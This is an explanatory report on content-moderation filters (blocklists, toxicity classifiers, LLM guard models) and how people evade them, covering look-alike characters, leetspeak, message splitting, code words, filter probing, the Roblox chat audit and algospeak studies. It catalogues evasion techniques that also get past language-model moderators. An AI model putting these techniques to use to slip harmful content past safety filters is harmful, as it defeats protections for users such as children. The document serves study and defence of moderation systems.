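# Keyword filters, toxicity classifiers and model-based moderation under deliberate evasion, across languages

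## What do keyword filters, toxicity classifiers and model-based moderators do?

Content moderation means deciding what may appear on an online service. Large services have long received more text than people can check by hand. Meta's *How technology detects violations* reports billions of posts a day on Facebook and Instagram, and thousands of reviewers. Services therefore run automatic filters, and companies that offer AI chatbots run similar filters on users' questions and the model's answers. A filter takes in text and returns either a verdict or a score that the service turns into a verdict.

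Three designs are in common use. A keyword filter flags any text that contains a word or pattern on a blocklist. A toxicity classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score how abusive a text is. Semantic moderation is meant to judge what a message means or does, whatever words it uses. It relies on either guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a policy, or general language models working from a prompt. People try to evade all three by deliberately rewording or respelling text so that it gets past the filter but stays clear to human readers.

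### Two messages, three filters

Suppose a forum member writes, "I was an idiot to leave my umbrella on the train." Another member writes to a newcomer, "Nobody here likes you, so do us all a favour and leave." The first message is harmless and the second is abusive.

If the forum's blocklist contains "idiot", the filter flags the umbrella message and passes the abusive one, which contains no listed word. *Auto Moderation*, Discord's technical documentation for its chat filter, lists four matching rules. A keyword can match a whole word, the start of a word, the end of a word, or any stretch of text, regardless of capitalization. In Discord's examples, "cat\*" catches "cat-sitter", "\*cat" catches "bobcat" and "\*ana\*" catches "bananas". Looser matching catches more variants of a keyword but also flags more harmless words. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM,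 and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, report that in 1996 residents of the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for the internet provider AOL because a profanity filter matched four letters in the town's name. Discord moderators can write their own lists in any language, but the ready-made lists cover only English.

A toxicity classifier learns from labeled examples rather than using a keyword list. Its developers collect comments, have people label them, and adjust the model's internal weights until its outputs come close to the labels. Early classifiers used counts of words and short character sequences. Later ones use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning near one another, and the newest of these also take the surrounding words into account. "Idiot" is common in abuse, so a classifier might give the umbrella message a score of 0.55 and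 the message to the newcomer 0.60 (both numbers are invented). The service then sets a threshold and flags any message that scores above it. A threshold of 0.5 flags both messages, 0.58 flags only the abusive one, and 0.7 flags neither.

The best-known classifier is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion, and lists separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and other attributes in 18 languages. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains a score of 0.6 as six raters out of ten calling the comment toxic, but that describes the training labels better than the model's scores. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points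 out that the scores correspond neither to rater agreement nor to severity, and that Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Researchers often picked thresholds study by study without recording why. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers, and after one such change the number of prompts that counted as toxic in a standard test set fell by 49%. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

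For semantic moderation, the forum first writes a policy, such as "Members may criticise themselves and each other's posts, but may not tell other members that they are unwelcome." A model such as gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy and the message as input and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. If it applies the rule correctly, it passes the umbrella message and flags the other. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary classifier, which is not given the policy and has to infer the rule from examples. The forum can change its rule by editing the policy, whereas a classifier would need retraining. However, OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than a model reasoning directly from the policy.

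Newer designs still need thresholds. PolicyLM, the small model that Ponak and colleagues describe, takes in a written policy but returns scores from 0 to 1. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from 2025, can answer "Controversial" as well as "Unsafe", and the service has to decide whether "Controversial" counts as a flag. Models also cannot recover context that their input leaves out. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example "don't tell your mum about our chats". This message is a warning sign of grooming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but harmless if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A filter that receives only the message cannot tell the two apart.

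### Where the filters sit

A platform can filter posts before they appear. Discord's tool can block a message and show the sender a notice. A plugin for the forum software Discourse used Perspective scores to warn users before they posted and to flag posts to moderators, with a separate threshold for each. On the streaming site Twitch, a tool also named AutoMod holds a suspect message until a moderator accepts or rejects it, and tells the sender it is being held, as Twitch (2016) explained at the tool's launch. Filters can also check posts that are already up. Meta's systems remove most violating posts automatically, often before anyone has seen them, and send doubtful ones to review teams. They also set the order of the review queue.

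People are doing a shrinking share of this work. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, describes newer systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online, where earlier ones covered about 80 languages, while people keep the most consequential decisions. In June, The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported a plan to have language models do over 90% of the review of certain formats by the end of the year. By November, employees were telling the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up (Harrison Dupré, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts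 could be true, because average performance across all languages can improve while performance in some languages gets worse.

An AI product can filter the user's request before the model answers, and the model's answer before the user gets it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists both kinds of filtering among the model's intended uses, along with labelling content on platforms. The two positions differ under evasion because a user chooses every letter of the request but controls the answer only indirectly.

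Many services chain several filters. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025) proposes a typical arrangement. A blocklist removes the most obvious abuse. A small classifier then passes messages with a toxicity probability below 5% and removes those above 95%. Language models check the messages in between, and human moderators review any that are still uncertain. OpenAI does something similar for topics such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content and a slower reasoning model reviews it. Chaining filters greatly reduces costs, but the later stages can't catch abuse that the small classifier confidently passes, because it never reaches them.

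### Counting the errors

A filter can let harmful text through or flag harmless text. If 1% of 1,000,000 messages are harmful, a filter that misses 20% of the harmful ones and flags 2% of the rest will let through 2,000 harmful messages and flag 19,800 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All messages | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

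The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that the filter lets through, here 20%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 80%. The false positive rate measures over-flagging and is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, here 2%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 8,000 out of 27,800, or about 29%. About seven in ten flagged messages are therefore harmless, even though the filter flags only 2% of harmless messages, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

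Precision therefore depends on the mix of messages as well as on the filter. On a test set that is half harmful, the same filter with the same two error rates would have a precision of about 98%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is also misleading, because the filter in the example reaches 97.8% while one that flagged nothing would reach 99%.

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is about 0.42 for the million messages and 0.88 for the half-harmful test set. Two filters with similar F1 scores can make opposite kinds of error. On chat from the game Dota 2, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen measured precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.61 for a small classifier, which gives an F1 of 0.74. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model that they tested on a sample of 100 messages, had precision of 0.63 and recall of 0.84, for an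 F1 of 0.72. The small classifier missed 39% of the abusive messages, while 37% of the messages GPT-3.5 flagged were not abusive.

All these figures are for one threshold, and raising it lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate. AUC is the chance that a system scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, so it does not depend on the threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. If three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful text scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. A blocklist gives no scores to rank, so Sabadin and colleagues measure it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful texts caught and the share of harmless texts let through. The filter in the table has a balanced accuracy of 0.89.

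### Tests built from look-alikes

Developers usually measure a classifier on held-out data, which are examples set aside from the collection used to train it. If most of the abuse in that collection contains certain words, a model that has learned little more than those words will do well on the held-out data too. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presents an English test suite designed to expose such shortcuts. It draws on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that work against online hate, and contains 29 tests with 3,728 short cases in all. Eighteen tests contain hateful statements, including threats, slurs, dehumanising claims, hate phrased as a question, and implicit hate, which contains no slur, profanity or open insult. The other eleven contain harmless look-alikes, each made by changing a hateful case as little as possible, as when "I hate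 immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". Other look-alikes quote a hateful sentence to condemn it, or use a slur that members of the group have reclaimed.

A system that scores well on the hateful tests and badly on their non-hateful look-alikes is responding to vocabulary, and the suite shows which words it responds to. The suite cannot predict precision on a live service because 68.8% of its cases are hateful, a much higher share than is typical of live services.

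*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with 36,582 cases. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally, and chose target groups that mattered in each language. The Hindi cases are written in Latin letters instead of the usual script. The team dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for innocent words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. The multilingual suite therefore does not test one of the harder kinds of over-flagging covered by the English one. It still proved useful as a check on held-out scores, since the team's own classifier had an F1 of 84.7 out of 100 on held-out Spanish tweets but 69.5 on the Spanish suite.

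Both suites include disguised spellings. Applied to the harmless word "banana" instead of a hateful one, the English disguises look like "bnaana", "banaa", "b a n a n a", "b4n4n4" and "ripebanana". The multilingual suite adds disguises that exist only in certain scripts, such as replacing Mandarin characters with others that sound the same.

### Three kinds of user

Ordinary users write without thinking about the filter. Some expect a block, disguise a word once, and give up if that fails. Persistent evaders learn from each block, change the message and send it again. Discord keeps the contents of its ready-made lists secret for this reason, but senders can still learn something about the lists from each block.

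Held-out accuracy measures how well a filter handles text from ordinary users. A set of disguised spellings, like those in the two HateCheck suites, comes closer to testing it against someone who tries to evade it once. Both are static tests, meaning the texts are fixed before the filter is run, so they reveal little about how it performs against a persistent evader, who searches for texts it misclassifies. A filter might catch 99% of ordinary abuse because nearly all of that abuse contains the same few hundred words. The 99% figure doesn't measure how much the filter catches once writers remove those words, and another filter with the same figure might rely on features that are much harder to change.

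Repeated attempts make a disguised message more likely to get past a filter. Suppose a filter misses 20% of disguised messages and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance should be higher for someone who learns from each block and will be lower for someone who keeps the one phrase that triggers the filter. The number of useful variants is also limited because the message must stay readable.

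An adaptive test measures this directly. A person or program rewrites each text in response to the filter's decisions, and the text counts as a miss only if it gets through with its meaning intact. The miss rate depends on how many attempts the test allows and on how much the filter reveals when it refuses a text (only the block, a score or a reason), so the rate means little unless both are reported.

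## Why does a list of forbidden words fail against people who know it is there?

A keyword blocklist compares sequences of characters, which computers store as numbers. Two characters match only if their numbers are equal. In Unicode, the standard numbering for nearly all the world's scripts, the Latin letter "a" is 97 and the Cyrillic letter "а" is 1072, though they look the same on screen. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of "paypal" written with two Cyrillic letters. Most readers would take it for the company's name, but a filter that lists "paypal" finds no match.

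Readers need much less precision than a word filter does. They recognise a word from its shape, its sound and the sentence around it, so "k1tten" barely slows them down. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) records players of the online game typing "n@me", which relies on the same ability. Even when the list is secret, a blocked sender can usually guess which word to change.

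### Counting the ways to write "kitten"

Suppose a forum blocks the word "kitten", each of its six letters has three readable forms (for the second letter, perhaps "i", "1" and "!"), and each of the five gaps between letters can hold nothing, a dot or a space. There are then 3⁶ × 3⁵ = 177,147 ways to write the word, and a list that contains only "kitten" catches one of them.

Many of the others would be hard to read. Nozza and Hovy (2022), in *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing*, surveyed 150 scientific papers to see how researchers mask swear words with asterisks. They point out that masked words are often unrecognisable, especially to non-native speakers. An evader whose audience includes non-native speakers therefore has to keep the changes small, but altering at most two of the eleven positions still gives 242 disguises (22 with one change and 220 with two).

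The forum can match all 177,147 spellings with a single pattern that lists the characters to match at each position, but the pattern covers only the substitutions its author thought of. If writers find a fourth readable form for each letter, the total rises to 4⁶ × 3⁵ = 995,328, and the pattern misses 818,181 of them. The moderator has to anticipate every substitution, because a writer can evade the filter with any one that was overlooked. This is why Nozza and Hovy call a forbidden-word list straightforward in principle but difficult to prepare.

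### Normalisation and its collisions

A service can normalise the text instead of extending the list, converting variant characters, spacing and spellings to one standard form before comparing the text with the list. Each kind of normalisation undoes some disguises but can also turn harmless text into a listed word.

| Normalisation | Disguise it undoes | Possible damage to harmless text |
|---|---|---|
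| Unicode compatibility forms | "ｋｉｔｔｅｎ" in full-width letters | "x²" becomes "x2" |
| Look-alike table | "kіtten" with a Cyrillic "і" | Russian "сор" (litter) becomes "cop" |
| Digits and symbols read as letters | "k1tten" | The number 808 becomes "bob" |
| Removing separators | "k.i t.t e.n" | "the kit tends to break" contains "kitten" |
| Allowing one edit | "kiten" | "mitten" and "bitten" count as "kitten" |

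Compatibility normalisation, part of the Unicode standard, replaces typographic versions of a character, such as full-width or superscript forms, with the ordinary character. It does not change Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, because they belong to a different alphabet, so a filter also needs a table of look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium publishes one that contains about 6,565 characters, according to the software blogger paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

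The Consortium's method reduces each string to a "skeleton". It splits accented letters into a letter and an accent, deletes characters that normally have no visible form, and replaces every remaining character with the representative of its look-alike group. It then splits any accented letters that the replacements produced. Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical.

The method was made for comparing names such as web domains, and it fits chat messages imperfectly. Its table groups the digit 1 with the small letter "l", so the skeleton of "k1tten" is "kltten", which doesn't match "kitten". A chat filter needs a separate rule for reading 1 as "i". The method also treats two strings as confusable if both are confusable with a third, even if they look less like each other. The Unicode Consortium accepts that the test is sometimes "overly inclusive" because measuring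 how close each pair of characters looks would take much more computing.

Different normalisations can also conflict. According to the title of paultendo's post, the look-alike table and the compatibility forms disagree on 31 characters. This can happen with a character like the archaic long s (ſ), which looks like an "f" but stands for an "s". A filter that uses both methods may therefore get different results depending on which it applies first.

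No table covers every look-alike. *Occluded Oculus* (2026), a paper on disguising one's writing style, cites earlier work by Cooper and colleagues, who found no tool that could convert all of them to Latin letters and had to repair the remaining text by hand. A service could instead turn the message into an image and read it with text recognition. That would catch look-alikes missing from the table, but it adds a step to processing each message.

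Deleting invisible characters can change what a text means. In Persian, the words for "a letter" and "names of" differ only by an invisible character that keeps two letters from joining. A dot can also be part of a word's spelling, as the raised dot is in Catalan.

Spaces cause the most obvious collisions. With spaces removed, "the kit tends to break" becomes "thekittendstobreak", which contains "kitten", and so does "A sewing kit, ten needles" once its comma is removed too. If the forum removed separators only where they fill every gap in a word, as in "k.i.t.t.e.n", both sentences would pass. But the rule would undo only 2⁵ = 32 of the 242 ways of spacing out the word, and "kit.ten" would still get through.

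Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Allowing one edit from "kitten" catches "kiten" and "k1tten" without any table. "K1tt3n" is two edits away, but so are "kitchen", "written" and "smitten". Short words cause more false matches, since "hat", "cut", "car" and "cart" are all one edit from "cat". A filter can reduce these errors by allowing edits only for long words, or by ignoring matches that are dictionary words. Evaders can get around the second rule by choosing a misspelling that is a real word.

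A service can also look for disguised words without trying to restore them. In *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, Huertas-García, Martín and colleagues (2023) trained models to mark camouflaged words in more than 20 languages. Their best multilingual model beat single-language models in most comparisons, with the largest gain in Italian, where F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.89. The team's own generator produced all the training and main test examples, so these scores mostly measure how well the model recognises the kinds of disguise it was trained on. The model also detected upside-down letters and emoticons standing in for letters that another tool had generated. Finding a disguise doesn't establish that a message is harmful, because plenty of people write "n00b" for fun.

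### The Scunthorpe problem

Blocklists flagged innocent words long before anyone normalised the text. Finding a listed word inside a longer, harmless one is called the Scunthorpe problem, because AOL rejected that town's name in April 1996.

RISKS Digest (1996), an online forum about the dangers of computer systems, reported that AOL's registration program would not accept Scunthorpe as Doug Blackie's home town. After several discussions with AOL staff in Dublin, he found that he could register if he spelled it "Sconthorpe". He had got past the filter by changing one letter, as an evader would. The computer scientist Rob Kling commented that some people might also have the surname Scunthorpe, and objected to services removing people's identities in the name of decency.

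Matching only whole words would have avoided the error. Language Log's *Taboo toponymy* calls searching for parts of words "much more dangerous". However, a whole-word entry for "kitten" misses "kittens" and "kittenish", and it misses far more in languages that build words from long chains of suffixes. A service can keep searching inside words and add a list of exceptions, but usually nobody thinks to add an exception until someone runs into an error.

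Facebook's filter made the same mistake years after AOL's. According to The Independent's *Facebook bans users from promoting posts with the word ‘Scunthorpe’ in them*, the band October Drift could not promote posts that named the town. Facebook seemed to approve the posts on appeal, but approval for last-minute announcements came after the concert. The band explained the cause in every appeal, but Facebook kept blocking the name.

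In May 2020, Twitter's anti-pornography filter over-flagged the name of Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister, and kept it out of trending topics, according to a Guardian article quoted in Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*. He dominated the news that week, and small misspellings of his name, such as "#cummnings", got past the filter and trended instead.

### Disguises that normalisation cannot undo

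When someone changes a listed word's spelling or spacing, or substitutes look-alike characters, the word is still in the message in some form. A fixed rule can restore it, but the rule will also match some harmless text. Reordered syllables are a borderline case, and Huertas-García and colleagues found them harder to detect than swapped characters or inserted punctuation. For example, "kitten" becomes "tenkit", which a program could restore by trying the syllables in every order. If the program also removed spaces, it would flag "ten kits".

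Other disguises leave no listed word to restore. A user can replace "kitten" with a euphemism such as "little furry friend", and there are far too many such phrases to list. A group can also agree on a code word, such as "umbrella" for "kitten". The forum can add "umbrella" to the list, but the filter will then flag posts about real umbrellas, and the group can choose a new word the next day.

Senders can also spread the meaning over several messages. If one message ends in "kit" and the next begins with "ten", the filter can join them and find "kitten", though joining creates new collisions. Joining does not help when the combined text contains no listed word. In the Roblox case, the player sent "what's your" and "n@me" separately. Neither half is a question by itself, and the complete question consists of words that no service could sensibly ban.

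Some abuse, such as a message telling a newcomer to leave the forum, uses only everyday words. Better normalisation of altered spellings doesn't help a filter catch it. If the normalisation works well, it may also give determined evaders a reason to switch to code words.

### What lists are still good for

People who defend lists mostly argue that they are inexpensive to run and easy to control. Standard search algorithms can check a text for every term in a single pass, so even a long list takes very little time and needs no special hardware. The same message always gets the same verdict. If a user complains, a moderator can see which entry caused the block and delete it, whereas a classifier's score has no single cause to remove. A new entry takes effect as soon as someone saves it, with no retraining.

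In December 2024 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, weighed these advantages for two tasks. Its *Volume 2 Service Design and User Choice* recommends that certain large or high-risk services check public posts against lists of web addresses known to host child sexual abuse material. A post matches if it contains a listed address or any address within a listed domain, with or without "https://" in front. Ofcom expects this matching to be "highly accurate", so nearly all the errors should come from the list. It therefore set conditions under which the organisations that compile the lists must check addresses before adding them, remove those that no longer host the material, and protect the list from tampering.

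The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, produces one such list and updates it twice a day. The foundation told Ofcom that three companies had used it to block 8.8 million attempts to reach listed pages in one month. That figure gives an idea of the volume that list matching can handle, but it doesn't measure how many people were blocked or how much harm was prevented.

Lists suit web addresses because changing one letter of an address usually breaks the link, whereas people can still read "kitten" with one letter changed. A sender could disguise the address and ask people to retype it, but that would probably put many of them off. The bigger weakness is that offenders can set up new addresses. The Association of British Insurers raised this about online scams, and Ofcom considered the point relevant here too, acknowledging that matching against known material does nothing about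 new material.

In November 2023, Ofcom proposed that large services search for keywords used to sell stolen financial details and other tools for fraud, because the sellers tended to use very specific terms. The consumer group Which? and the fraud-prevention body Cifas were among those who replied that criminals change their vocabulary to avoid detection. Others warned of many false positives, and Reddit argued that compiling keyword lists by hand does not scale. The proposal required the lists to be updated at least every six months, which the Financial Conduct Authority thought could be too slow. Ofcom dropped the measure and left fraud to a broader consultation, which SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* describes.

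The replies relied more on professional judgement than on measurement, and none showed that keyword detection was useless against fraud. Several respondents wanted to keep it as one tool among others. The objections are still persuasive, because these sellers have a financial reason to keep changing the words they use, and only their buyers need to understand them.

Lists therefore work best on strings that have to stay exact, such as known links, phone numbers and invitation codes, and on text by writers who aren't trying to hide anything. Nozza and Hovy built a dictionary of 203 profanities in five languages to mask swear words in scientific papers. They consider a dictionary feasible for that purpose but think it would struggle on social media. On an ordinary forum, a list can remove routine swearing with little effort and serve as a stopgap when a new insult or scam link starts to spread.

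More false positives are also acceptable if the list only sends messages to a reviewer, because a mistake then takes some of the reviewer's time but doesn't remove anyone's post. How many are acceptable depends on the harm. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, told Ofcom that services already use keyword lists to find content about suicide and self-harm. It argued that the risk of false positives should not outweigh the value of reducing people's exposure to that content.

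## How do users change their language after being blocked, and what holds them back?

Researchers outside a platform rarely see which messages its filter blocked, so much of what they know about evasion comes from interviews and posts that got through. Roblox, an online games platform with many underage players, is an exception because its chat filter replaces blocked text with hash marks that players can see. In the 2026 audit of Roblox chat that recorded a player typing "n@me", researchers used those marks to find players whose messages had been blocked, then looked at what they typed next.

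### What the audit recorded

Researchers from the University of Arizona and Arizona State University audited chat in four popular Roblox games, on public servers in the 9+ and 13+ age tiers. Roblox has no interface for downloading chat, so they recorded the chat window and converted 336 hours of video to text, as Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words* explains. They collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had visibly masked text in 88,273 messages, about 4% of the total.

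The team first wanted to know what the filter had let through. Two million messages were too many to read, so they tested four language models as assistants on 2,000 conversations that two people had labelled. The best was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only 31% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe (precision), and it found 71% of the unsafe ones (recall). The researchers therefore kept only the 5,208 conversations from the full collection that the model labelled "absolutely unsafe". They read 440 of these, sampled by category, and confirmed 322 (73%). The confirmed cases included grooming, sexual content, bullying, threats, talk of self-harm and requests for contact details.

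The team calls its results a lower bound because the model missed so much. That is fair for the kinds of abuse they found, since there may well be others, but not for the raw counts, which include many false alarms. The standard was also strict, as the model was told to count "damn" and "hell" as unsafe. The audit cannot give a miss rate for Roblox's filter, because nobody outside the company knows what text the hash marks replaced or how much of it was harmful.

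The users in the audit were getting past a filter that already did more than match strings against a blocklist. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes a filter that had long combined rules with specialised AI models. The auditors also saw signs of this, since the filter sometimes masked a whole phrase instead of one word.

### Six ways of trying again

To study evasion, the researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users whom the filter had already caught, and identified six patterns. The table illustrates each pattern as if the filter had masked the word "kitten".

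| Pattern | What the user might type next |
|---|---|
| Splitting the text over several messages | "kit", then "ten" |
| Restating it in another form | "Kittens are what I have" after "I have kittens" |
| Altering the spelling | "kitn" |
| Using an abbreviation or code word | "KTN" |
| Swapping letters for digits or symbols | "k1tt3n" |
| Probing | "KT", then "why does it block that", then "the pet that starts with kit" |

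Splitting was the most frequent pattern in the messages read for the audit. It suits chat because a sender can add the missing piece a second later, and readers see the lines one under another. Most of the other tricks are old, but the audit adds evidence that people use them in response to being blocked, often trying several in a row. Users who probe the filter this way are doing a crude adaptive test by hand, without a researcher's patience or record-keeping.

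The sample provides little evidence of how common any of this is. The researchers concentrated on users with at least seven masked messages, when the average was less than one masked line per user. They stopped reading once new users no longer added new patterns. People who gave up or moved on after seeing one row of hash marks are mostly missing. The audit describes persistent evaders, though the researchers found that a small number of users accounted for most of the masked messages.

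### What the hash marks give away

When a filter masks one word of eight with hash marks, the sender knows which word to change. If it removes the whole sentence, the sender knows only that something in it was blocked and has to guess what. In both cases, the sender can try again and find out immediately whether the new wording gets through.

Roblox shows its moderation decisions because many players don't know the rules. Since March 2026 it has rewritten some profanity instead of masking it, so that an impatient, sweary message becomes "Hurry up!". Everyone in the chat is told that the system changed the text, and the sender still sees what was not allowed, so rephrasing hides little from an evader. It may still make evasion less rewarding, because readers can guess a word masked by hash marks but can't recover it from a polite sentence.

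Roblox also reports that warnings and time-outs in text chat reduced filtered messages by 5%. Users getting better at evasion could also explain that drop. But penalties arising from abuse reports, which come from people who could read the message, fell by 6%, so some users probably did change their behaviour, though both effects are small.

The digital rights group EFF, writing about platforms' secret recommendation systems, argues that a good security system should work even if the adversary understands it. Text filters fall well short of that standard, so hiding their decisions might be safer. In live chat, though, secrecy has limits, because senders can usually tell from the replies whether a message arrived. The audit had no comparison group with invisible masking, so we can't tell from it how much evasion the hash marks cause.

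### What Roblox has changed

Help Net Security's May 2026 report on the audit includes no comment from Roblox. In August 2025, the company had responded to a lawsuit from Louisiana's attorney general by saying that no system is perfect and that bad actors adapt to evade detection (Roblox, 2025).

In March 2026 Roblox added very large language models to the filter to handle cases that the specialised models classify with low confidence. Roblox says the combination is better at catching letters replaced by digits or symbols, and that missed attempts to share or request personal information became 20 times rarer. It gives no starting figure, so the remaining miss rate is unknown. The audit's recordings probably predate this change.

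A separate classifier looks for personal information, which matters because groomers often try to move a child to another app. Roblox (2025) released this classifier publicly and explained how it uses repeat attempts to improve it. One method selects training data from users whom the classifier flagged in some conversations but not in the ones that followed. Those later messages are more likely to contain wording that the classifier missed, so human labellers check them and Roblox uses them to train the next version.

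On English chat, this classifier had a recall of 98% at a false positive rate of 1%. If that rate held across the 6.1 billion messages Roblox users send each day, the filter would raise about 61 million false alarms daily. A filter at this scale can therefore catch few doubtful spellings without flagging too many harmless messages.

The classifier's later scores suggest that filters become less accurate over time. According to Roblox, version 1 had an F1 of 94% on English chat and 83% on chat in all languages at release. In the documentation for version 2, Roblox reports that version 1 scored 63% on a refreshed test set in 2026, while version 2 scored 91%. New disguises probably explain part of the drop, but the two test sets differ, and version 1 was given only the target user's messages while version 2 also read the surrounding conversation. The auditors recommended reading the conversation,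 which directly addresses splitting. According to the safety-tools organisation ROOST, Roblox has also published a set of synthetic chats built around evasion techniques so that other developers can test their own classifiers.

These gains are uneven. *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026) reported in late November that Roblox had disabled chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates.

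Masking is also only the visible part of the system. Roblox says it runs a tool called Sentinel that looks for signs of child endangerment and passes cases to trained analysts. A message the auditors counted as escaping the filter could still have led to an investigation.

### Algospeak and its price

People on other platforms use many of the same disguises for less sinister reasons. On social media, such evasive wording is usually called "algospeak". Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 creators on the video app TikTok, some of whom wrote "lebean" for "lesbian". The creators tried to predict how TikTok's algorithm would treat their videos so that they could avoid penalties they saw as unjustified and still reach the right viewers. By their account, over-flagging had pushed them into evasion, as it did the AOL customer from Scunthorpe.

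Algospeak is meant to evade automated moderation while remaining understandable to people, which limits how far a writer can change the wording. *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) found that algospeak helped creators avoid penalties but often got in the way of making good content.

Deutsche Welle, a German news broadcaster that works in 32 languages, ran into the same problem. Its staff told the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation* that they use symbols, numbers and asterisks on TikTok to keep their videos from being flagged. They avoid euphemisms because these can be too specific to one language, culture or group. The disguises they chose are the easiest for strangers to read, but also the easiest for a filter to undo.

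### Two falling curves

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, turned this trade-off into a model. As a writer disguises more of a message, a filter becomes less likely to detect it, but fewer readers understand it. The Stanford team draws both as S-shaped curves that start high and fall. For understanding, the formula is

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here d is the amount of disguise, such as the number of altered words, and U is the share of readers who still understand. β is the value of d at which U falls to half, and α sets how steeply U falls. The team calls β the "majority understandable modulation", since most readers no longer understand beyond that point. Readers who share more background with the writer have a higher β.

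Detection, D(d), falls in the same way. An evader who wants to reach as many people as possible should choose the d that maximizes U(d) × (1 − D(d)), the share of readers who would understand the message multiplied by the chance that it gets through.

Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose α is 1 for both curves.

| Situation | Half of readers lost at | Half of messages pass at | Evader's best choice | Audience reached |
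|---|---|---|---|---|
| General audience, weak filter | 4 altered words | 2 altered words | 3 altered words | 53% |
| General audience, better filter | 4 | 4 | 4 | 25% |
| Group with a shared code, better filter | 6 | 4 | 5 | 53% |

The evader can still get past the better filter here, but has to disguise one more word and loses more than half the audience. If the readers share a code, the evader gets all of that audience back.

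### What happened when models did the reading

To test the idea, the team wrote 20 English sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identified the words that most affected its verdict. For each sentence, a researcher then made versions with one to five of these words altered, using each of seven strategies, which included respelling, abbreviations, emoji, paraphrases and code words. This produced 700 items. Seven language models classified each item as misinformation or not. In a separate task, the team tested whether the same models could recover the original words.

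Code words evaded GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, more effectively than character swaps did. Half of the sentences passed as harmless when they contained about 2.7 code words each (another table in the paper gives 3.7 for the same model). When the researcher swapped characters within words, the model still caught over 80% of the sentences at the highest level of substitution. Swaps such as "@" for "a" are so common that the model seems to recognize the words anyway.

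Code words reduced understanding much more than they reduced detection. GPT-4o-mini correctly recovered a single code word only 40% of the time, and the fitted curve for understanding fell below half at 0.85 code words. Most strangers would therefore stop understanding a writer well before the filter started to fail. In all seven models, understanding fell to half before detection did, at an estimated 0.5 to 1.2 code words compared with 1.7 to 3.7 for detection.

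Across all strategies, detection fell significantly as disguise increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and understanding fell significantly in 33. Some of the curves fit the data so poorly that the halfway points estimated from them are almost meaningless. This was especially true for respelling, where there was often little decline to fit.

The study's main weakness is that language models acted as both the filter and the readers, with no human participants. It therefore shows what models can recover, and human readers may do better or worse. The scoring was also harsh on some disguises, because a model had to reproduce the original word almost exactly. Reading "little furry friend" as "cat" would count as a failure if the original word was "kitten", even though the reader had understood the message. This probably makes paraphrases look harder to understand than they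 are. Real evaders also choose code words that they expect their readers to know, whereas the models had to interpret each one without preparation.

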